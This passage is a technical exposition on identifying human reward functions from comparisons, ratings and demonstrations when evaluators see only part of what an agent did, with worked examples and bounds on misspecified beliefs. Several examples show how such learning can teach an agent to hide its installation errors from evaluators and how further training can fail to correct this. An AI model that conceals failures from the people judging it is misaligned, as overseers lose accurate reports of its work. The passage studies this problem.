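A learner can also combine judgements from people who have the same values but interpret the logs differently. In case A, the log that reports CUDA could come from the ordinary command or from the one that hides errors. Suppose the first evaluator gives the ordinary command a probability of 0.3 and the second gives it 0.7, and the learner knows both numbers. (The papers don't work through this case.) Let a be a change to the return of the ordinary success and b a change to the return of the success with hiding switched on. Neither evaluator's feedback changes only if

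0.3a + 0.7b = 0 and 0.7a + 0.3b = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a = b, and then both a and b must be zero. Feedback from both evaluators therefore rules out this direction of the ambiguity, which feedback from either one alone would not. With the true returns, both evaluators expect a return of 11 after seeing the log, and the only solution is a return of 11 for both kinds of success.

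If both evaluators give a hidden failure one shared probability after both logs that don't mention CUDA, the trade between hidden failures and quitting remains, even if their beliefs about the successes differ. Suppose instead that the first evaluator gives a hidden failure a probability of 0.4 after either log, and the second gives it 0.6. With r = 1, they expect returns of −2.4 and −3.6 after an empty log. The second expectation is lower by 1.2, which is 0.2 times the gap in return between quitting and a hidden failure. A hidden failure must therefore return 6 less than quitting, so the ambiguity is zero.

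In general, the learner can stack the belief matrices and apply the rank test to the combined matrix. With comparisons, however, each evaluator's choices leave a separate constant undetermined. In case A, both evaluators recognise a visible failure with certainty, so its return links the two constants. Without such a link, pooling may fail. For example, if the agent could only produce y or z, and both looked the same, neither evaluator would have anything to compare. Ratings would still identify both returns if one evaluator gave y a probability of 0.3 and the other gave it 0.7, provided they used the rating scale in the same way.

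Ratings would also be far more practical than comparisons in case A. Let e₁ and e₂ be the learner's estimates of the returns that the first and second evaluators expect after the CUDA log. The learner infers that a success with hiding is worth 2.5(e₁ − e₂) more than an ordinary one. With p = ½ and r = 1, hiding looks better once this exceeds 1, so the learner must measure e₁ − e₂ to within 0.4. But both evaluators expect 11 after this log and, with a suspicion of ½, at most −2 after any other. With β = 1, they choose a different log about once in 440,000 comparisons. For 0.4 to be two standard errors, the learner would need about 22 million comparisons from each evaluator. If ratings had a standard deviation of 1 and no rounding, 50 from each would be enough. Lotteries would also avoid the problem, since the person could compare the log that reports only the drivers with a lottery that gives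 a small chance of the CUDA log and a visible failure otherwise.

The assumption that the evaluators have the same values matters more than the amount of data. Suppose the first evaluator likes having CUDA more, and would give either kind of success a return of 12 instead of 11. The learner would attribute the disagreement to the evaluators' beliefs and infer that hiding adds 2.5 to the return of a success, so it would recommend hiding errors.

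One person can replace both evaluators. The developers could prepare two pools of runs, one in which 30 percent of the successes come from the ordinary command and one in which 70 percent do, and tell the person which pool each log comes from. A person who believes them would hold each evaluator's belief in turn, and the learner wouldn't have to assume that two people have the same values.

### When comparisons cover only the current policy

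In case B, leaving out the log of a single mistake made the return function ambiguous. Such gaps are normal in many RLHF systems because the data come from the policy being trained. Observation sequences that this policy never produces don't appear in any comparison, which amounts to deleting their rows from the matrix B. Deleting rows can enlarge the kernel but never shrink it.

An agent in case A that already behaves perfectly installs the drivers and then uses the ordinary command. It produces only two logs, one that reports CUDA and one that reports the drivers and a failure. Γ has rank 6, but with only two rows of B, BΓ has rank 2, so the ambiguity has dimension 4. From the person's choices, we can learn only that a success has a return 15 higher than a visible failure. These calculations are not in the papers.

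Suppose the person still thinks that either command could have produced a success, with p_W = ½, and the learner uses plain gradient descent, starting with all rewards at zero. The learner converges to rewards of 5 for W and W_H, −10 for L and 0 for everything else, including a hidden failure. With p = ½, the expected reward is then −2.5 for the ordinary command, 0 for quitting and 2.5 for hiding errors, so training would teach the agent to hide its errors even though the judgements were of a perfectly behaved agent.

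More rounds of training don't necessarily correct this. Once the agent hides its errors, a new log appears that shows only the drivers. The person expects −2 after seeing it, so the learner learns that this log is 13 worse than a success. If the learner fits both rounds of data starting from zero, it assigns −6.8 to L and −4.8 to L_H, and still values hiding 1 higher than the ordinary command. The person can't tell a hidden failure from an agent that quit, so the learner splits the penalty between L_H and T.

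Collecting more data from the improved policy works better when the person sees everything, though only for some errors. If the learner overvalues a trajectory, the agent starts producing it and the person's judgements correct the mistake. An undervalued trajectory can stay undervalued because the agent avoids it. When the person has only a partial view, overvaluing can persist too, because the new trajectory may produce an observation the person has already seen.

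### Demonstrations and what the demonstrator knows

Learning a reward function from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. A demonstration depends on how the person values their options, so it can reveal something that their judgements of finished episodes don't. In the gamble, comparisons of o₁ and o₂ give

G(x) − ½G(y) − ½G(z) = 1.792,

while the rate at which the person takes the safe action themselves gives

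G(y) − ½G(x) − ½G(z) = 0.144.

Neither equation identifies the return function alone, but with G(z) = 0 the two together give G(y) = 1.386 and G(x) = 2.485. The papers don't include this combination, but it is an instance of Skalse and colleagues' theorem about sources that can't be ranked against each other. The demonstrator needs to know only what each action tends to produce, and doesn't need to see whether the result was y or z.

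*MAVRL* (2026) provides experimental evidence from a grid world that different kinds of feedback complement each other. Demonstrations gave precise reward estimates along the expert's path but left large regions uncertain. Comparisons covered more of the grid, but a model trained on them could assign high rewards to states that the agent merely passed through often. Ratings located the goal, and orders to stop located the dangerous areas. A model trained on all four closely reconstructed the true rewards. The reported uncertainty doesn't separate what more data of the same kind would resolve from what it never could, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement was due to identification.

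Demonstrations in several environments can be enough to identify the return function without any comparisons. Suppose the same person also demonstrates in a version of the gamble that succeeds 60 percent of the time. They now choose the safe action with log-odds of 1.386 − 1.491 = −0.105. This is lower than in the original version by one tenth of G(x) − G(z), so G(x) − G(z) must be about 2.49, and G(y) follows. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves that when demonstrators value some randomness in their actions, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. For demonstrators who always act optimally, *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that a learner with a free choice of environments needs only a few.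 When the choice is restricted, a simple greedy rule for picking the next environment reveals nearly as much as possible.

These results concern people who see the state they are acting in. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) distinguishes a learner who sees only part of the demonstration, such as a robot whose view is blocked, from an expert who sees only part of the state while acting. For the blocked view, the survey describes a method by Bogert and Doshi that ignores the hidden steps and matches only the visible ones.

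The expert with a partial view is closer to the person in Lang and colleagues' model. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits Choi and Kim with extending inverse reinforcement learning to such experts. Economists and engineers study a similar problem, which they call structural estimation. In *Structural Estimation of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2020), neither the decision-maker nor the researcher sees the state, but both see a signal related to it. The researcher tries to infer the parameters of both the reward and the environment from records of signals and actions.

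An argument similar to the one about formats, though not in the papers, gives a lower bound on what demonstrations leave undetermined. Let C be the demonstrator's belief matrix, with one row for each complete history of their observations and their own actions. The value of any plan they could follow is an average of the entries of C·G, weighted by the probability they assign to each history under that plan. Adding an element of ker C ∩ im Γ to G therefore changes no plan's value, so a person who chooses actions by their value would act as before.

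C can contain much more information than B, because demonstrators know what they did. In case A, the person who types the command knows whether they switched hiding on. If they did and no success message appears, they know the installation failed. Their actions and the log together show which of the eight trajectories occurred, so C is injective.

Noisy demonstrations then identify the return function in case A, which one evaluator's comparisons could not do, however many there were. With β = 1, p = ½, r = 1 and the rewards of S and T set to zero as before, the log-odds at the start of trying CUDA at once instead of quitting are −5 with the ordinary command and −6 with hiding, so R(L) = −5 and R(L_H) = −6. Once the drivers are in place, the log-odds of each command over quitting are ½R(W) + ½R(L) = 2.5 and ½R(W_H) + ½R(L_H) = 2, so both successes have a reward of 10. The rate at which the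 person installs the drivers instead of quitting gives R(I) = 1. But the learner needs to see the person make obvious mistakes, such as trying to install CUDA without its drivers. A demonstrator who always acted optimally would show only that the ordinary command is at least as good as the alternatives.

When the demonstrator's own actions don't reveal the hidden state, demonstrations leave some ambiguity about the return function. Suppose a person makes backups, half of which are silently corrupted, and never finds out which. Their demonstrations depend on the average return of a good backup and a corrupted one. If their beliefs are accurate, an agent with the same observations needs nothing more, because changing the return function by an element of ker C ∩ im Γ doesn't affect the value of any policy it could follow. An agent that can inspect the disk also needs to know how much worse a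 corrupted backup is, to decide whether a repair is worth the time.

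## When the human's beliefs are unknown or wrongly modelled

So far the learner has known the belief matrix B. In practice it would have only the person's choices, which depend on B and G only through the product B·G.

### Beliefs and values in one number

Suppose a person's choices show that their expected return after seeing a particular log is 5, on a scale where an empty log is worth 0. They may be certain that the return was 5, think that 0 and 10 are equally likely, or think that there is a 10 percent chance of 50 and a 90 percent chance of 0. People with these three beliefs would answer every comparison in the same way, so no amount of such data can tell the beliefs apart.

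If the rows of B can be any probability distributions, the learner can infer almost nothing about G from the comparisons. (This result and the calculations with the examples below are not in the papers.) An average of returns can take any value between the lowest and highest return, so any return function with a large enough gap between the two can produce the observed choices under some beliefs. The learner can infer only that the gap for G is at least as large as the gap between the person's highest and lowest expected returns across the logs.

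Assuming that the person only believes in trajectories that fit the log helps a little. In the gamble, o₁ can then only mean x. If we set G(x) to its true value of 2.485, the person expects a return of 0.693 after o₂. If the learner knows that the person gives y and z equal probability, the returns of y and z must lie equally far above and below 0.693. Without that knowledge, one return can be any value above 0.693 and the other any value below it.

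Installation case B, where the comparisons identified G, shows what this costs. The person expects 3.5 after the log that reports only Python, and quitting at that point returns 1. If they give a silent NumPy success a probability of p_D, its return must be

G(SIWT) = 1 + 2.5/p_D.

The human's true belief, p_D = ½, gives a return of 6, but a learner that doesn't know p_D can conclude only that the return is at least 3.5. If NumPy installs half the time, the default settings are worth 0.5 + 1.25/p_D and the verbose option is worth 2.5. The default settings are better only if p_D is below 0.625, and the comparisons contain no information about p_D.

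Much less is lost in the server example. If the person gives the late failure y a probability of q after o₂, the log-odds of 2 equal (0.75 − 0.5q) times the difference in reward between up and down. Since q is between 0 and 1, this difference must lie between 2.67 and 8. All the returns depend on this one difference, so every value in that range ranks policies in the same way and only the scale is lost.

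In the noisy channel, the person sees the wrong one of two labels with probability ε. If ε is unknown, feedback cannot even show whether the person prefers a or b. Suppose one person prefers b, with returns of −1 for a and 2 for b, and trusts the labels, with ε = ⅓. This person expects a return of 0 after o_a and 1 after o_b. Another person who prefers a, with returns of 2 for a and −1 for b, would expect the same returns after each label if they thought the labels were usually wrong, with ε = ⅔.

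### Inferring a planner and a reward together

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a more general impossibility result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at NeurIPS in 2018. They study a learner that is given exactly what a person would do in every state and has to infer the person's reward function. They call whatever turns the reward function into behaviour a planner, which includes all of the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the behaviour if the planner produces that behaviour when given that reward function.

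"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce the observed behaviour. An agent acting on the person's behalf therefore cannot rule out any reward function from behaviour alone. The paper cites a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever policy the agent follows, some reward function makes its regret (the return it loses compared with the best policy) at least half of the largest regret possible.

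Demonstrations in several environments were enough to identify the reward when the learner knew how the demonstrator chose actions. They don't necessarily help when the demonstrator's planner is unknown, since the planner could also account for the behaviour in the new environments.

The usual response to a result of this kind is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward function, and find three absurd pairs that are about as simple as any compatible pair can be:

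- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere
- a planner that greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing whatever the person does
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing whatever the person does

A short program can construct each of these pairs of planner and reward function from the behaviour. Worse, reversing both parts of any sensible pair gives another pair that takes only a few more symbols to write down and implies that the person wants the opposite.

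Lang and colleagues' model rules out all three absurd pairs because it assumes that the person compares expected returns and is more likely to choose the higher one. Different beliefs can still make a reversed reward function fit the same choices, as in the noisy channel. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a strong hand that loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want money and believe, from the odds, that she will win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe, from his confidence, that he will. The two reward functions are negatives of each other, and Alice is rational under both.

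### Whether simplicity could be enough

Nobody disputes the first theorem, but the claim about simplicity is open to objection. A preference for simple explanations leads to the wrong answer only if the sensible pair is more complicated than the simplest way to generate the behaviour. Human behaviour is itself complicated, so a complicated pair might still be its shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann present the pair's greater complexity as a conjecture and describe most of their arguments for it as qualitative.

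A second objection is that the argument would also apply to physics. A complete record of events fits the absurd law that exactly those events happen, yet physicists do well by looking for simple laws.

One defence of the conjecture is that a physicist's theory only has to predict what happens, including what would happen in other circumstances. A learner could predict everything a person would do without dividing their behaviour into aims and mistakes, but the sensible pair has to contain that division. For example, the pair implies that paying more for chocolate after seeing a high number is a mistake, but paying more for better chocolate is not. If the division doesn't follow simply from the behaviour, it makes the pair longer.

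The objection weakens the claim about simplicity, but it is of little use to a learner that has only comparisons. A preference for simplicity is itself an assumption added to the data, and it's hard to see how it would help in the noisy channel, because returns of −1 and 2 with a flip rate of ⅓ are no simpler than returns of 2 and −1 with a flip rate of ⅔.

### Assumptions that do separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are. These assumptions can't come from observation alone. They point out that if Alice is playing cards with Bob, we could find out what she wants by watching her when she knows his cards, though we already make many normative assumptions whenever we interpret other people.

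The equivalent for comparisons is to show the person some trajectories in full. In the gamble, full views of x, y and z would give the differences in return. The learner could then set G(z) to zero and infer from the choice between o₁ and o₂ that the person expects a return of 0.693 after o₂. This is half of G(y), so the person must give y a probability of ½. By then the learner already has G and doesn't need the belief, so the method is useful only if the person reasons in the same way about other logs that the developers can't open. And if three or more trajectories could have produced a log, one expected return doesn't determine their probabilities.

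Developers could also measure the belief with a bet. The person chooses between receiving a prize if the trajectory was y and receiving the same prize with a stated probability. The probability at which they are indifferent is their belief in y, provided that the prize is worth as much to them after y as after z, which is again an assumption about their values.

A third possibility is to assume that a few numbers determine all of the person's beliefs. Suppose someone judges the noisy channel by Bayes' rule with an even prior, and the learner doesn't know their ε. Sometimes they see one label and sometimes two independent ones. Two labels that disagree leave them at even odds. Compared with that, one o_b raises the return they expect by (½ − ε)(G(b) − G(a)), and two o_b labels raise it by more. The ratio of the second increase to the first is

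1/(ε² + (1 − ε)²),

which doesn't depend on the returns. For ε = 0.4 it is 1.923. The learner can solve for ε, but it gets two answers, 0.4 and 0.6, because the formula is the same when ε and 1 − ε trade places. If the returns differ by 3, the learner finds the 3 but not its sign. It has to assume that the person thinks the labels are right more often than wrong, which seems safe for most labels.

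The measurement also has to be very precise. At ε = 0.45 the ratio would be 1.980, so a 3 percent error in the ratio is enough to change the estimate of ε from 0.4 to 0.45.

### A small error in the belief matrix

Developers can more realistically hope to know B approximately. Lang and colleagues prove that when the ambiguity is zero, a small enough error in B causes at most a proportional error in G.

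Suppose that the learner uses B + Δ instead of B, and let A be the matrix B + Δ restricted to return functions in im Γ. The person's choices still come from B·G. If A has more rows than there are unknowns, there may be no return function that reproduces B·G exactly, so the learner picks the one that comes closest in the sense of least squares:

G̃ = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(B·G)

When Δ = 0, this formula recovers G. If no exact fit existed, a learner that minimised the usual loss on choices would get a slightly different result from the formula's.

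Three numbers determine how far G̃ can be from G. The size ρ of the error is a bound on the factor by which Δ can stretch a vector. L and s are the largest and smallest factors by which B changes the length of a return function in im Γ. The theorem requires

ρ ≤ L and ρ ≤ √(L² + s²/2) − L,

and it guarantees that

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ · ‖G‖ · (L/s²)(12L²/s² + 1).

The double bars denote the ordinary length of a vector. The same bound applies to the error in the value of any policy.

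As s shrinks, the theorem allows less error in B and gives a weaker guarantee. Some change of length 1 to the return function changes the person's expectations by only s, so the learner has to divide by s to recover G, which magnifies the error in B when s is small. For small s, the allowed error is only about s²/(4L), and the guaranteed bound grows with 1/s⁴. When s reaches zero, the rank of BΓ falls below the rank of Γ, and comparisons no longer identify G.

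A shorter argument, which is not in the paper, gives a stronger bound. On im Γ, B·G = A·G − Δ·G. The matrix (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ undoes A, so applying it to both sides gives

G̃ = G − (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ(Δ·G).

The smallest factor by which A changes lengths is at least s − ρ, so undoing A stretches a vector by at most 1/(s − ρ). Therefore, whenever ρ is below s,

‖G̃ − G‖ ≤ ρ‖G‖/(s − ρ).

If the rows of the learner's matrix sum to one, as probabilities should, Δ maps every constant return function to zero. We can then subtract the average return from G before measuring its length. Without this step, adding 1,000 to every return would make the guarantee far weaker even though the actual error would stay the same.

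### The noisy channel with the wrong flip rate

Suppose the true flip rate is 0.4, the prior is even, and the learner assumes a flip rate of 0.45. With returns of −1 for a and 2 for b, the person expects 0.2 after o_a and 0.8 after o_b. The difference between these expectations is 0.6, which is the true difference of 3 multiplied by 1 − 2 · 0.4 = 0.2. The learner divides 0.6 by 1 − 2 · 0.45 = 0.1 and infers a difference of 6, twice the true one.

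Other assumed rates give:

| Flip rate the learner assumes | Inferred difference (true difference: 3) |
|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.5 |
| 0.35 | 2 |
| 0.40 | 3 |
| 0.45 | 6 |
| 0.49 | 30 |
| 0.55 | −6 |

Underestimating the noise by 0.05 shrinks the estimated difference by a third, while overestimating it by the same amount doubles the difference. If the learner's estimate of the noise exceeds ½, it concludes that a is better.

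Here L = 1, s = 0.2 and ρ = 0.1. The theorem covers only errors up to √1.02 − 1, or about 0.01, so the assumed rate would have to be within 0.005 of the true one. At that limit, the inferred difference is at most about 5 percent too large, but the theorem guarantees only that the error is no more than 75 times the length of G. The theorem is useful for proving that the error shrinks in proportion to ρ, but its constants are too loose for deciding how accurately to measure beliefs.

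Lang and colleagues also give a simpler bound for square, invertible belief matrices. It allows errors up to s/2, which is exactly 0.1 here, and limits the error in any policy's value to 5 times the length of G. The shorter argument gives a bound equal to the length of G, and this bound can't be improved in this example. After subtracting the average, the true returns are −1.5 and 1.5 and the inferred returns are −3 and 3, so the error is exactly as long as G.

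If a and b are the only trajectories, doubling the difference between their returns doesn't change which policy is best, but it can once there is a third. Let trajectory d have a return of 1.4 and a label that the person always recognises. The agent can produce d, or take an action that leads to b 70 percent of the time and to a otherwise. This action is worth 0.7 · 2 − 0.3 · 1 = 1.1, so d is better. The learner infers returns of −2.5 for a and 3.5 for b, so it values the action at 1.7 and recommends it over d.

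### Errors in the choice rule

The learner may also be wrong about how people turn expectations into choices. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies a learner that assumes one rule for how a reward function produces data, while the data come from another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward function that would have produced the same data under the assumed rule. The paper mainly covers demonstrations, but its definitions apply to anything one can compute from a reward function, including choice probabilities.

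Suppose the assumed rule would be good enough if it were correct. According to one of the paper's lemmas, a wrong rule is then harmless if and only if the real person behaves as the assumed person would with an equivalent reward function. "Equivalent" could mean, for example, that the function ranks all policies in the same way. A wrong value of β meets this condition because it only rescales the rewards. The wrong flip rate also meets it when a and b are the only trajectories, but not when d is present, because the error widens the gap between a and b without changing the return of d.

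Another of their lemmas implies that changing the feedback format won't help a learner with the wrong B. If the learner's model can fit the person's exact expected returns, but the learner would still go wrong when given them, it will also go wrong with any data computed from them, such as comparisons or rankings.

Sometimes the data show that the assumed choice rule is wrong. Suppose a person who sees everything chooses at random in 10 percent of comparisons. In the gamble example, the log-odds fall to 0.969 for x over y, 1.208 for y over z and 2.000 for x over z. Under the rule, the first two should add up to the third, but their sum is 2.178. A learner can detect the error by checking this sum. If it doesn't check, its answer may depend on which pairs it uses. For example, if the gamble succeeds 58 percent of the time, a learner that uses x over y and y over z correctly favours the gamble,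 while one that uses y over z and x over z favours the safe action.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) study how large the error in the inferred reward can get. Their measure of distance between reward functions ignores potential shaping, redistribution and scale. It runs from 0 to 1, and is 0 exactly when two reward functions rank all policies the same way. They conclude that when the reward is inferred from demonstrations, very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

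This does not contradict Lang and colleagues' theorem, because the two results measure error differently. A person with β = 1 who sees everything chooses the better of two trajectories 50.25 percent of the time if their returns differ by 0.01. If a slight quirk lowers this to 49.75 percent, the learner infers a difference of −0.01. The inferred difference is off by only 0.02, but the inferred reward ranks policies in exactly the opposite order, which is the largest possible error on Skalse and Abate's scale. The mistake matters little if 0.01 is a small difference in return, but the learner can't tell whether it is when β is unknown.

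Real people depart from the formula. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data simulated from the standard models. A partial view allows a kind of error that can't arise when the person sees everything. The person has to judge uncertain outcomes, and the model assumes that they care only about the average.

Suppose the person in case B is cautious and values a log at its expected return minus half the standard deviation. After seeing the log that shows only Python, they think returns of 1 and 6 are equally likely. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation is 2.5, so they value the log at 2.25. A learner that knows their beliefs exactly but not their caution infers a return of 2 · 2.25 − 1 = 3.5 for the silent success, instead of 6. It then values the default settings at 1.75 and recommends the verbose option, which is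 worth 2.5. Any penalty above a fifth of a standard deviation causes this mistake.

As in case B, the learner couldn't detect its mistake from the comparisons. The person's choices are also identical to those of someone who isn't cautious but gives the silent success a probability of ¼. Developers who measured the belief separately and found it to be ½ would still need to know how the person feels about risk.

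## Replacing beliefs over trajectories with beliefs over features

We have so far assumed that the person assigns a probability to every trajectory that could have produced a log. This is plausible when there are only two trajectories, but not when a row of B has billions of entries. A person judging an agent's work is more likely to have a few impressions, for example that it finished most of the job and probably broke something along the way. Lang and Forré replace the belief matrix with such impressions.

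### Features and their strengths

In this model, the person thinks in terms of n features, such as how many rooms a cleaning robot tidied and how many things it broke. The set of features is called the person's ontology. Every trajectory ξ has a strength for each feature, and the strengths form a vector λ(ξ). The person's values are a vector R of weights, one per feature, and the return is the weighted sum

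G(ξ) = λ(ξ) · R.

After an observation o, the person believes the features are present with strengths ε(o). They judge the observation by applying the same weights to these believed strengths, so the observation return is now ε(o) · R.

The learner knows λ and ε and has to find G. It may also know that R lies in some linear space V of allowed weights, for instance because it knows that two features matter equally.

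A weighted sum of the features "tidy" and "nothing broken" can't directly express that the person only values a tidy room if nothing in it is broken. We can fix this by adding a third feature, "tidy and nothing broken". The learner then also needs to know the probability the person gives this combination, which can't be worked out from the probabilities of the other two features. Someone who gives "tidy" and "nothing broken" a probability of ½ each could give the combination any probability from 0 to ½.

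Ordinary reward functions are a special case with one feature per state. The vectors λ(ξ) are then the rows of Γ, the weights are the rewards, and the believed strengths of a person with belief matrix B are the rows of BΓ.

The earlier model of beliefs over trajectories is also a special case, with one feature per trajectory. The feature for the trajectory that occurred has strength 1, and all others have strength 0. The weights are the returns, the believed strengths are the rows of B, and V is im Γ.

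The feature model also covers people whose beliefs no belief matrix can describe. In the server example, the discounted time up and the discounted time down always add up to 1.75, and averaging over trajectories preserves this sum. A person who estimates the two amounts separately might guess 1.5 and 0.5, which add up to 2, so no probabilities over the three trajectories could produce this pair. With rewards of 4 for up and 0 for down, the person values the log at 6, and a learner that knows their two guesses can interpret this number correctly.

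### When the believed features are enough

Let Λ be the matrix whose rows are the vectors λ(ξ), and E the matrix whose rows are the vectors ε(o). Then G = Λ·R, and a person who rates every observation reveals E·R. A change R′ to the weights leaves all ratings the same if it lies in both ker E and V, and it changes the return function by Λ·R′. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes to the return function:

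Λ(ker E ∩ V).

With one feature per trajectory, Λ is the identity matrix and this set is ker B ∩ im Γ, the ambiguity in Lang and colleagues' theorem. Lang and Forré call a model complete if its ambiguity contains only zero. If a model is complete, different weights may still fit the ratings, but they all give the same return function.

They prove that a model is complete if the believed vectors ε(o) span the vectors λ(ξ) of all trajectories that can occur. This extends their earlier condition on the rows of Γ and BΓ, and it means that each λ(ξ) is a sum of believed vectors with some weights w:

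λ(ξ) = Σ w(o) · ε(o), summed over the observations o.

Taking the product with R on both sides gives G(ξ) as the same weighted sum of the ratings ε(o) · R.

If V contains all weight vectors, the condition is also necessary. When some λ(ξ) lies outside the span, there is a vector R′ that is perpendicular to every believed vector but not to λ(ξ). Adding R′ to the weights changes the return of ξ without changing any rating.

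The cleaning robot shows both outcomes. (This example and its numbers are not in the papers.) Suppose each tidied room is worth 2 and each broken object −3. The person looks at photos of the rooms and listens to a sound recording, and suspects that one object broke even when the recording is quiet:

| What the person sees and hears | Rooms they think are tidy | Objects they think broke | Rating |
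|---|---|---|---|
| four tidy rooms, quiet | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| two tidy rooms, quiet | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| four tidy rooms, crashes | 4 | 3 | −1 |

The believed vectors span the plane, so the model is complete. The first two ratings differ by 4 because their believed vectors differ by two tidied rooms, so each tidied room is worth 2. The first and third differ by 6 because their believed vectors differ by two broken objects, so each broken object is worth −3. If the robot tidies three rooms and breaks nothing, the learner can calculate the return as 1.5 · 5 − 1.5 · 1 = 6, although this person never believes that nothing broke.

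Now suppose there is no sound recording. The person assumes that the robot breaks one object for every two rooms it tidies, so after seeing photos of four, two and zero tidy rooms, their believed vectors are (4, 2), (2, 1) and (0, 0). These vectors lie on one line, so the ratings of 2, 1 and 0 fit every pair of weights for which twice the value of a tidy room plus the value of a broken object equals 1.

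The true weights, 2 and −3, satisfy this equation, and so do 0.5 and 0. Under the true weights, a careful robot that tidies three rooms and breaks nothing has a return of 6, and a hasty one that tidies four rooms and breaks two objects has a return of 2. Under the other weights, the careful robot has a return of 1.5 and the hasty one still has 2. The learner couldn't work out which robot is better from more photos of the same kind.

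Restricting the weights can make this second model complete. If the learner knows that breaking an object is 1.5 times as bad as tidying a room is good, only one unknown is left, and the equation gives weights of 2 and −3. As in the installation problems, the engineer has to supply this knowledge.

### Ratings, comparisons and the constant

Lang and Forré assume in their main results that the learner receives the observation returns as numerical values, and they cover comparisons in an appendix. As before, comparisons leave an additive constant undetermined unless something else fixes the zero of the return function.

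If the model is complete and can represent a constant shift, comparisons determine the return function up to an additive constant. Representing a constant shift means that V contains a weight vector R₁ with λ(ξ) · R₁ = 1 for every trajectory ξ and ε(o) · R₁ = 1 for every observation o. Suppose that R and R̃ produce the same comparisons. Then E·(R̃ − R) has the same entry c for every observation, so R̃ − R − cR₁ is in ker E. Since the model is complete, adding this vector to the weights changes no return, so G̃ = G + c.

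Ordinary reward functions with a fixed horizon already include the constant reward R₁. In other models, an engineer can add a feature that has strength 1 in every trajectory and every observation.

Without such a vector, a complete model may identify the return function from ratings but not from comparisons. Suppose, in a variant that isn't in the papers, that the cleaning robot's owner always assumes exactly one object broke and sees photos of four, two or zero tidy rooms. The believed vectors (4, 1), (2, 1) and (0, 1) span the plane, so the model is complete. The ratings are 5, 1 and −3, and the last is the value of a broken object.

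From comparisons, the learner can infer only that each pair of extra rooms adds 4. The broken object contributes the same amount to every observation return, so it cancels out of every difference. A value of 0 for broken objects therefore fits the comparisons as well as −3 does, and with a value of 0 the hasty robot looks better than the careful one.

Ratings succeed here only because the learner knows that a rating of zero means the robot tidied nothing and broke nothing. If the person's scale had an unknown zero point, ratings would fail too. We can check this by adding the feature that always has strength 1. The believed vectors become (4, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and (0, 1, 1), which span only two of the three dimensions, so the model is no longer complete. In the version with the sound recording, the extended vectors are independent, and comparisons identify the return function up to a constant.

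### Replacing the person's features with others

The learner still needs to know which features the person uses and how strongly they believe in each. Lang and Forré weaken this requirement with a relation between models that they call covering. Let the true model have the matrices Λ and E, and let the learner use another model with matrices Λ̂ and Ê, possibly with entirely different features. The learner's model covers the true one if for every allowed R there is an allowed R̂ such that

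Λ̂·R̂ = Λ·R and Ê·R̂ = E·R.

The learner's model can then reproduce the returns and ratings of any person the true model could describe. If the learner's model is also complete, it can replace the true model, and any weights that fit the ratings will give the correct return function.

To see why, let R̂* be the weights that covering guarantees for the person's actual values. They reproduce the ratings and the true returns. The learner may find different weights R̂ that also reproduce the ratings. The difference R̂ − R̂* is then in ker Ê, and because the learner's model is complete, the difference doesn't change any return. So Λ̂·R̂ = Λ̂·R̂* = G. (The printed theorem has the observation return instead of G in its last part, but the proof gives G.)

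A complete covering model can exist only if the true model is complete, because covering can't add information that the person's judgements lack. If some change to the true weights altered the returns but not the ratings, a covering model would have to reproduce that change, so it would be incomplete too.

A second theorem describes covering as a translation between ontologies. It requires a matrix Ψ that turns the learner's feature strengths into the person's, both for what happened and for what the person believes:

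λ(ξ) = Ψ·λ̂(ξ) and ε(o) = Ψ·ε̂(o).

If such a matrix Ψ exists, the learner can use the weights R̂ = Ψᵀ·R, provided its model allows them, because λ̂(ξ) · (Ψᵀ·R) = (Ψ·λ̂(ξ)) · R = λ(ξ) · R. The same calculation works for the believed strengths.

For the converse, we assume the true model allows every weight vector. If R gives weight 1 to the person's first feature and 0 to the others, the return equals the strength of that feature. Covering provides weights R̂ that reproduce this strength from the learner's features, and these weights form the first row of Ψ. Repeating this for each of the person's features gives the whole matrix.

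The learner can fit R̂ directly to the ratings without using Ψ, whose existence guarantees that suitable weights exist. But a single matrix has to work for both equations, so the learner's features must accurately describe both the world and the person's beliefs, including the mistaken ones.

### A symmetry in the person's values

Lang and Forré illustrate covering with symmetries. This example is simpler than theirs and uses invented numbers. A robot can tidy the east bedroom, the west bedroom, both or neither. The rooms are equally large, and the person values each tidy room at 3, so swapping the rooms doesn't change how much the person values the outcome. The true model therefore needs only one feature, the number of tidy bedrooms.

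After each run, the person learns from a message how many of the two rooms the robot tidied, and rates the run 0 for none, 3 for one and 6 for both. The message doesn't name the rooms, and when only one is tidy, the person thinks it is equally likely to be the east room or the west room. The learner wrongly assumes that the person gives the east room a probability of 0.9.

If the learner uses one feature for each room, its believed vectors are (0.9, 0.1) for one tidy room, (1, 1) for both and (0, 0) for none. The matrix Ψ = (1, 1) adds the two strengths in each vector, giving 1, 2 and 0, which are the numbers of tidy rooms the person believes there are. The learner's model therefore covers the true one, despite its error about which room the person has in mind.

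The model is also complete, since (0.9, 0.1) and (1, 1) span the plane. With a and b for the values of the two rooms, the learner solves

0.9a + 0.1b = 3 and a + b = 6,

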